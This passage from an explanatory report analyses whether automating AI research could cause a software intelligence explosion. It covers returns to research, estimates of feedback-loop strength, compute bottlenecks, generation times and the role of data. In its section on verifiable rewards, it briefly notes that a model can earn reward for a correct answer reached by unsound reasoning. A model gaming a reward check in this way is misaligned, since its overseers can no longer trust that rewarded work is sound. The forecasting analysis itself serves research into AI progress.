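Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Let *r* = λ/β. As efficiency rises, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* equals 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Because *r* is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, economists can estimate it from human research before machines take over the work.

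Bostrom's fastest case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. He assumed that a given percentage improvement never gets harder, but an explosion would still occur if it did, as long as β stayed below λ.

For the same reason, showing that ideas get harder to find does not refute the argument for an explosion. In the chip figures that Thorstad used against Bostrom, research effort doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, which makes *r* about 5. Chip research became much harder, but progress in a field with those returns would still accelerate sharply if its products could do the research. This did not happen in the chip industry because transistors cannot do research.

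### A fizzle, a steady climb and an acceleration

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a small example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One artificial researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

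| Case | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | *r* | Efficiency after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling | 2, 6, 18 … | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 0.63 | 16 times the start |
| Steady | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 2, 2 … | 1 | 4,096 times the start |
| Accelerating | 2, 3, 4.5 … | 2, 1.5, 1.1 … | 1.71 | infinite at month 8 |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to write them.

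The table also assumes that two researchers write twice as many papers as one (λ = 1). Suppose instead that doubling the workforce raises output by only 41 percent (λ = 0.5). Then each doubling in the accelerating case takes 6 percent longer than the last, so growth slows instead of speeding up. The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam expects something like this. He argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster but does little to help them solve harder problems, and that the gains shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows.

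Eth and Davidson judged which case resembles the real world by using estimates from Epoch AI, which compared growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The best estimate of *r* for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimization), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. An early analysis suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models as for computer vision. Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* is probably above 1, so software alone could produce an explosion.

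They also calculated how *r* affects the speed of progress. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and *r* is 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and about a week. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. By their rough comparison, that is similar to a year's progress today from better software, better chips and more spending combined. Progress can therefore be fast enough to matter even while it is slowing down, especially if it begins with systems as good as the best human researchers.

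These estimates of *r* are shaky, and the range for computer vision alone includes both a fizzle and an explosion. The number of people in a field is a crude measure of research effort because it leaves out changes in their computers and possible changes in their average ability. The computer vision estimate is also for training efficiency, whereas the number of AI researchers a chip can run depends on the efficiency of running a model. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to the lack of strong evidence.

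### Fifteen percent per point

The small example lets AI improve only by becoming cheaper to run, but real systems also become more capable. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better algorithms raise capability, and greater capability adds to research effort. To avoid the dispute over the term "recursive self-improvement", the team measured only the strength of this feedback, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the work.

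They calculate that strength by multiplying three quantities: the return to research *r*, the capability gained from better algorithms, and the research effort gained from more capability. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and fill in the numbers as follows:

1. Algorithmic efficiency triples each year. The number of researchers and the stock of chips also roughly triple, so research effort does too. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives *r* = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
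2. Across many models, multiplying training compute by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) goes with a gain of about 6.5 ECI points. A doubling is worth about 4.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
3. The product reaches 1 if one more ECI point raises research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

If efficiency triples in a year, the ECI rises by about 7.1 points. If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, compounded continuously, research effort also triples, which is just enough to triple efficiency again. This is why the threshold is 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

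To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, they looked at a longer stretch, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 together with its coding agent. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster, and one well-known trial found that it slowed them down. In a later survey, published with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point.

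On these numbers, the loop's strength is 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56, a little over half the threshold. The loop would have reached the threshold only if the 16 points had made research about twelve times as productive.

A feedback loop of this strength still speeds up progress that has other causes. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, each unit of progress this produces leads to another 0.56 of a unit through better AI, which leads to another 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units. AI could therefore more than double the pace of AI research even though the process couldn't accelerate by itself. If the supply of people and chips stopped growing, progress would gradually slow down.

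### How firm is the nine percent?

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and an engineer who works four times as fast does not produce four times the research if the experiments still have to wait for chips. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Over the same 16 points, gains of that size would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

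The threshold of 15 percent is just as uncertain. The tripling every year is a 2024 estimate that covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's more recent estimate, which covers the whole process of making a model, is a tenfold gain every year. At that rate, all else equal, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below the reported 9 percent. But research effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies are putting in much more effort for the same progress, *r* is lower and the threshold is higher. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, so outsiders can't tell which correction is larger.

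The assumption that better algorithms are as good as more compute may also be wrong. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some new methods may therefore help little until a company has the chips to train a larger model. This would weaken the feedback loop in a company with a fixed stock of chips, although such a company would also have more reason to look for methods that suit small models.

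Still, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped anyone. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have been worth about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration had not begun but could begin soon.

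### Naam's lower estimate

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model and finds that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. With the self-reported fourfold gain, less than a doubling would be enough. Most of the difference comes from differing estimates of how much research AI adds. With the other numbers unchanged, Naam's range implies that AI made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points.

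Naam believes the impressive numbers measure activity more than research. His best example is OpenAI, where each researcher's use of AI rose 124-fold, counted in tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He also points out that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores suggested. He adds that Anthropic has described more powerful AI as key to *maintaining* its pace, as one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find about as fast as the tools improved.

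The number of experiments is a better measure than the number of tokens, but it probably understates what AI contributes. A researcher with good tools may choose better experiments or learn more from each one, and a shortage of chips can limit the number of experiments however good the ideas are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, and saw no strong diminishing returns. This makes Naam's range look too low, but it does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, since a loop at half the required strength would also eventually double the pace.

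Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. His estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues both imply that the loop was too weak in 2026, but they differ on how far it had to go. A loop at 0.56 could cross the threshold with one or two good generations of models, whereas a loop at 0.1 would need AI to become a very different kind of researcher.

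### Why growth cannot become infinite

In the table above, efficiency becomes infinite at month 8. The Jones model also reaches infinity in a finite time whenever the exponent on *A* is above 1, even at 1.001. Nobody believes this would happen, but nothing in the equation indicates what would prevent it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that the infinity comes from treating the feedback loop as instantaneous.

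In a differential equation, every tiny improvement immediately starts producing further improvements. Real AI systems have to be designed, trained and put to work before they can help with the next one. Ord calls the time one round of this loop takes the generation time. If it can never fall below one week, at most 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability is still finite at the end of the year. For example, if capability grows in proportion to its square, the differential equation reaches infinity in a finite time. If each round instead adds the square of the current capability, the total soon becomes enormous but is finite after any number of rounds.

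Infinite growth in a finite time therefore requires infinitely many rounds in that time, and two conditions have to hold:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero so fast that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount, but they don't have to get larger. Adding one unit per round is enough.

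This reverses the usual picture, in which the size of the improvements drives the explosion. Yudkowsky's old argument about ever-faster doublings of computing speed meets both conditions, but only because he assumes that each round takes half as long as the one before.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and improving the main training run takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but changing only that software would soon stop helping. He considers it plausible that progress would first speed up as machines replaced people in more of the improvement loop, then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate once generations could get no shorter, and finally level off.

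A constant exponential rate can still be extremely fast. If each round in the accelerating case brings one doubling, and no round can be shorter than two weeks, the doublings reach that limit after about six and a half months, when efficiency is 64 times its starting level. Growth is then exponential at 26 doublings a year, or a factor of 67 million. Ord's result rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but it still allows growth fast enough to raise nearly all the same concerns.

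Ord's result also affects how to read the data. Suppose a measure of capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. In the Jones model, rising growth rates mean that capability will become infinite within a finite time. Ord shows that if this pattern continues, capability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, since a benchmark score does not show how quickly the rounds of improvement are getting shorter.

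### What the equations still take for granted

Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow depends on two quantities he never mentioned. The returns to research must be high enough for more and better researchers to outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and each round of improvement must become short enough for the gains to compound quickly. Both can be measured, at least in principle, so they are a much better basis for the debate than arguments about Turing and chimpanzees.

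But the measurements of *r* come from human research, and the models assume that AI agents doing research would hit diminishing returns at the same rate. They may hit them sooner. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train fastest. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but nearly stopped finding any after a few thousand dollars of a run. Human contributors kept finding them, at roughly $2,500 for each further percent. An AI that finds only the easy improvements would give a company a single boost, even if the feedback looked strong at first.

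The calculations also treat the strength of the loop as constant, but Cunningham and colleagues expect it to change. AI will probably help more with some parts of the work than with others, and the parts it cannot speed up will come to limit overall progress. Some parts also have limited room to improve. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress feeds on itself for a while and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is holding it back.

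Other assumptions concern the remaining hurdles. The simplest equation leaves out experiments, and with them the question of whether extra researchers can make up for scarce experimental compute. A single number for capability can't represent AI that gets better at improving algorithms without getting better at much else. Holding the stock of chips fixed leaves out the chips bought with the money that better AI earns. Those chips would strengthen the loop, though more slowly.

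Ord proves that whether growth becomes infinite depends on the entire future relationship between capability and progress, so no measurement over a limited period, however precise, can establish or exclude it. Small errors also matter near the threshold, because a feedback strength of 0.95 leads to a very different future from one of 1.05. Published estimates for 2026 differ by much more than that, ranging from about 0.1 to 0.56.

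## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce computing power

In the simplest model of the feedback loop, chips are used only to run artificial researchers, so doubling efficiency doubles the research. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, because nobody can reliably tell from theory whether a change to a network's design will help. If the number of chips is fixed, a growing number of artificial researchers have to share them, and at some point another million researchers may add almost nothing.

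### Where the chips go now

AI companies already use far more computing power to find out what works than to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, based on reports of what the company told its investors. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, where final runs accounted for 12 percent of this spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax.

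The other 90 percent at OpenAI, which people often describe as experiments, also paid for generating synthetic data and training models that the company never released. The figure measures spending, and chips sit idle more during experiments because of failed jobs and debugging, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Automation could make the competition for these chips extreme. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run about 20 million artificial researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate divides the roughly ten trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day by the half a million or so that AI agents in one set of tests used on up to a day's work. It assumes that expert-level systems would need about as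 much compute to run as today's, and that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for research, leaving none for customers.

Suppose a company has 2,000 human researchers and 200,000 chips for experiments, or 100 chips per researcher. If 20 million artificial researchers replaced them, every 100 would share one chip.

### How high the ceiling is

Economists describe such cases with a formula called the constant-elasticity production function. Let *K* be the computing power available for experiments, *L* the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and *Y* the pace of progress in algorithms, all set to 1 today. Then

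*Y* = [α · *K*^ρ + (1−α) · *L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of computing power, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. Instead of ρ, economists often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is the percentage by which companies change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result.

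If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows indefinitely, a negative ρ makes *L*^ρ shrink to zero, so *Y* approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 1/2), this limit is 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.5 it is 2² = 4, so even an unlimited supply of researchers could make progress at most four times as fast as today.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
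| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

The rows differ little with ten times the labour but enormously with a million times. So data from a period when the ratio of labour to computing power changed only modestly can't show which row is right.

At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, *Y* = *K*^α · *L*^(1−α). Output has no ceiling, but adding labour alone still brings diminishing returns, and how quickly they diminish depends heavily on the weights, α and 1−α. Ho and Whitfill estimate the weights from spending, since in a competitive market an input's share of the budget should equal its weight. They put computing power at about two-thirds of research spending. A thousand times the labour alone would then make research only ten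 times as fast. Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who thought a thousand times faster would make progress fifty times as fast corresponds to a labour weight of 0.57 instead of a third.

These weights also affect whether progress can accelerate by itself. In the Cobb-Douglas case, better algorithms increase labour but not computing power, so the return to research *r* must be multiplied by labour's weight before it is compared with 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research run from about 1.2 to 1.9. With a labour weight of a third, the results are all below 0.7, which would be too low for progress to accelerate by itself.

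If researchers and computing power are complements, the condition for a software-only explosion is much harder to meet. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Even a fixed team of humans would then make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A ceiling still allows a burst of progress. Suppose algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, and unlimited researchers suddenly bring the pace to its ceiling of 4 times today's. Suppose also that β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, is about 1, as in the averages Chan and colleagues use. Efficiency would rise 5.4-fold in the first year instead of threefold, but it would then grow by the same amount each year instead of multiplying. After three years it would be 14 times its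 starting level, compared with 27 times on today's trend. Today's trend, however, depends on companies adding people and chips every year. If the ceiling were 32, efficiency would rise 36-fold in the first year and stay ahead of today's trend for more than four years.

### Two answers from the same 27 observations

Economists can estimate σ from how companies change what they buy when prices change. Whitfill and Wu tried this for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with data from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of its headcount, average pay and research compute, and of the price of renting chips.

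They first treated raw computing power as the input and found a σ of 2.58. When researchers became one percent more expensive relative to computing power, the companies' ratio of computing power to staff rose by about 2.6 percent. Researchers and computing power look like good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

They then replaced raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size keeps pace with the company's largest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by training compute. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

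The results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. If they did so because it was getting cheaper, they were treating it as a substitute for researchers. But the largest models grew faster than calculation became cheaper. If calculation costs a tenth as much but a frontier model needs a thousand times as much of it, a near-frontier experiment costs a hundred times as much. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something whose price is rising faster than pay apparently have trouble doing without it.

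Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They point out that if raw computing power were the right input, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the answer, which counts against the first result. But the second result depends on estimates of research compute, because companies don't publish those figures year by year. A news report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes in effect that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

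If research compute is always a third of training compute, then holding training compute constant also holds research compute constant, and only headcount can vary. The estimate near zero is therefore based on how hiring changed with prices and contains no independent information about experiments.

The one-to-three ratio is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research". If research means everything except the final runs of released models, research exceeded training by about nine to one. An error of the same size every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed as the companies grew would. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

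### Davidson's case that chips would not bind early

With so little evidence from AI itself, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. An Epoch AI post used a σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ceiling of about five with equal weights, and concluded that a software-only explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson's reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which means ceilings from about 2 to 100. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that models of AI-driven growth usually set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, which would mean ceilings of only 2 to 4.

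Davidson thinks such figures are a weak guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also describe the effect of adding workers to a factory, while AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. These are eight guesses about human talent, but they give some reason to expect that better researchers would get more out of the same chips.

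He also argues that a shortage matters less once people have had time to reorganize around it. Over decades, economies behave roughly as the Cobb-Douglas function predicts, perhaps because businesses invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks. But finding new ways to do research with few chips may require experiments, for example to learn which small tests predict the results of large ones.

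His best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than computing power as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, and twice as many artificial researchers. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for acceleration is again that *r* exceeds 1.

A sceptic can answer that near-frontier experiments are the ones that matter. If a useful test has to take, say, one percent of a company's computing power, the company can run only a hundred at a time, however efficient its algorithms become. Greater efficiency makes each test model more capable, but it also makes the company's final model more capable. Chan and colleagues accept this and conclude that the limited data rule out a software-only explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier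 training runs.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of the company's chips. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed down.

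The historical argument is good evidence against a σ close to zero. It is weaker evidence that a fixed supply of chips would be enough, because the total computing power for experiments grew enormously over the same decade. Researchers could run fewer tests at the size of the latest model but far more at every smaller size. During a software-only explosion, they could run more of those smaller tests only by reducing the computing power each one needs.

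Extrapolation matters in Whitfill and Wu's model too. If a team can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run as from the frontier run itself, it can do a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same computing power. A fixed advantage like this speeds up progress but doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. The computing bottleneck goes away only if artificial researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs as their numbers grow, and nobody has measured whether they would.

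Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising runs early, optimize every part of the software and come up with much better ideas. They could also run smaller experiments, an option that has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. He expects researchers to find some route to better AI that needs few experiments, such as improving the software around a model, and he thinks one would be enough.

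These suggestions make a ceiling of 2 look too low, but several of them save computing power only once. Stopping a run halfway, for example, halves the computing power it uses, but repeated halving soon leaves nothing to measure. The sceptic Davidson imagines at the start of his note similarly argues that even after researchers have fully optimized their experiments, they still need more of them because ideas keep getting harder to find. Davidson also admits that his opponents could simply accept a low maximum speed, and that this position is worth exploring. His own belief in a high maximum comes mostly from thinking through such examples and talking to AI researchers.

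His earlier work with Eth in effect assumed ρ = 0, which he now considers a bit too high, and he puts the most likely range between −0.2 and 0. He believes the difference hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but under his own formula it seems to matter earlier. With a thousand times the labour, research is 10 times as fast if ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast if ρ = 0. At 100,000 times the labour, the figures are 20 and 316. A tenfold speed-up is still large, so he is right that research could accelerate dramatically at first, even with a ceiling of this kind.

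Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Tadepalli's simulations produce a software-only explosion 49 percent of the time, but the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the result assumes that a shortage of it doesn't hold back research.

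### Gains that appear only at large scale

Davidson's case depends heavily on small experiments being a good guide to large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied the sources of past improvements in algorithms. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern model, removed well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power. Combined, the improvements they tested gave a gain of 7.9 times, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

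Even with published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total at small scale stayed below a hundred. They explain most of the difference by two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run:

- **The Transformer**, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In their small experiments, the Transformer needed between an eighth and a twenty-ninth as much computing power as the LSTM, and the advantage grew as the models got better. Extrapolated to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the gain from an LSTM to an early Transformer is about 350 times.
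- **A better balance between model size and data.** In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. In 2022 a DeepMind team corrected it with what is known as the Chinchilla rule. The correction makes little difference at small scale but saves a factor of 3.7 at the same 2023 scale.

Together these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Those gains total a factor of 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

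If most gains need large training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips may have trouble even finding them, because an idea that greatly improves a large model can do little for a small one. The estimates of *r* may also be too high. Chan and colleagues warn that because research effort and computing power grew together, some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on the growing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which the size of the training run limits how far better algorithms can improve a model. Once that limit is reached, even perfect researchers could make no further progress without new chips.

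The evidence for this is itself an extrapolation. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 1.5 billion in GPT-2. The figure of 350 depends on a trend among small models holding for runs far larger than any the team could afford. The experiments also leave out changes in training data and everything invented after 2023.

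This limitation also supports Davidson's argument. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, but by comparing several sizes they found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a patient team could have spotted the better design without a frontier-sized run. The Kaplan rule, however, was wrong partly because it came from runs that were too small, and companies that followed it would have wasted computing power on large models until someone ran larger tests. Chan and colleagues cite both the Kaplan and the Chinchilla papers as evidence that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales. But the two papers gave different answers, so small experiments can be useful but aren't safe to rely on.

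### Measuring it directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data will not settle much, because the available measures of research effort and progress are crude and an explosion would lie far outside the conditions in which economists have tested the Jones model. They propose giving researchers random computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. Random budgets would separate the effect of chips from the effect of talent, since the best researchers normally tend to get the most chips. They also propose testing systematically whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones.

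Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to randomize the amount of labour. Suppose doubling the researchers speeds up a project by 5 percent, doubling the chips speeds it up by 10 percent, and doubling both doubles the pace. The two inputs would then be strong complements. If doubling the researchers alone came close to doubling the pace, chips would not be much of a bottleneck, at least in that range. Because such trials are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of some researchers, or asking research managers how much more they would get done in each case.

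Another advantage of using AI agents is that a company can give one team a thousand times as many of them as another, with the same chips for experiments, which would be hard to do with human researchers. That would test the part of the table where the predictions differ most. But the results would be for today's agents, which stopped finding improvements to NanoGPT after a few thousand dollars of spending, and better agents might do more with the same chips.

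Ho and Whitfill admit that experiments will not answer every question. To find out whether a method works at the frontier, someone has to train a frontier model, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

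## Training data, reliable feedback and the research people still do

Even a company with all the chips it could use would need something for its AI to learn from, such as examples to imitate or problems with a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Games supply such problems without limit, which is one reason people who expect a takeoff like to cite game-playing programs.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, also learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rules determined who had won each game, and training then adjusted the program's estimates of which moves were promising and which positions were winning. Better estimates made both the program and its opponent stronger,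 so the training games improved too.

The rules of each game determined the result, so AlphaZero could not win by merely appearing to play well. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. To learn AI research in the same way, a system would need a rule that quickly and correctly determines whether a piece of research was good.

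### Rewards that a program can check

After pretraining, companies train language models further with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program hands out the reward:

1. The model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a function to write that must pass certain tests.
2. It writes several attempts, each with its own reasoning.
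3. The program checks the attempts.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it produces more text like the successful attempts.

Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with the jump in ability that many users noticed in early 2025. Code and mathematics benefited most, because a computer can test code in seconds or compare a final answer with the known one. Nobody can write such a test for a legal strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail, and a new drug needs laboratory and clinical trials. Even in mathematics the check is imperfect, since a correct answer reached by wrong reasoning can earn the same reward as a sound argument.

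The bias towards checkable work helps self-improvement in one respect, because programming is easy to check and is a large part of AI research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes many versions of a program and keeps the ones that score best. AlphaEvolve found faster routines for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in neural networks, and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres.

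*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) compared 22 fields and concluded that whether a field gets an improvement loop depends on whether a program can check the work, rather than on how good the models already are. The biggest missed opportunities were in five fields where models were competent but had no target a program could check.

### How much of the progress came from data

Researchers who estimate algorithmic efficiency usually credit algorithms with any progress that more computing power does not explain. Epoch AI concedes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, because part of this progress comes from better data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks most of it does.

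Millidge compares Qwen3, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, with Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Their designs and training methods are practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to data. Llama 2's training data was mostly random web pages, whereas Qwen3's included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, aimed at the abilities that benchmarks measure.

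AI companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they use training environments such as exact copies of shopping websites where an AI agent can practise. Millidge put the revenue of two data-labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each. He counts verifiable rewards as a major improvement in algorithms, but notes that they too depend on good data.

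If Millidge is right, some of the progress that economists credit to research ideas came from paying people to write down what they know. A self-improving system would then have to replace those people as well as the researchers. Millidge came to expect human-level AI slightly later than he had before, because a model that needs so many worked examples seems to lack something essential to learning.

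He called his evidence "just vibes", but he proposed to test his claim by training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, using the same computing power each time. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment with designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains seem to overlap, because by the article's yearly figures they come to a factor of about 15 together, less than the 44 that multiplying them would give.

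This supports Millidge's view for small models. The largest runs used a tiny fraction of the computing power of a frontier run, and small models probably gain more from carefully chosen data because they have less capacity to spare for low-quality data. The main benefit of new designs may also be that they make very large runs possible, which the experiment could not measure. Most newer datasets are better selections from the same web scrape, and there is a limit to how much companies can refine a fixed stock of text.

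AI systems could do much of this data work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the article cites, noted that automated researchers could improve datasets by choosing the data in a new way, training a model on it and seeing whether the model does better. A copy of a shopping website is software, so coding agents can build that too.

AI can also invent the training problems. Chen and colleagues describe R-Zero, a system in which one model sets problems at the limit of what another can solve, and both improve without human-written tasks. R-Zero is about as close to AlphaZero as language models have come. Such methods work best where a program can check the answers.

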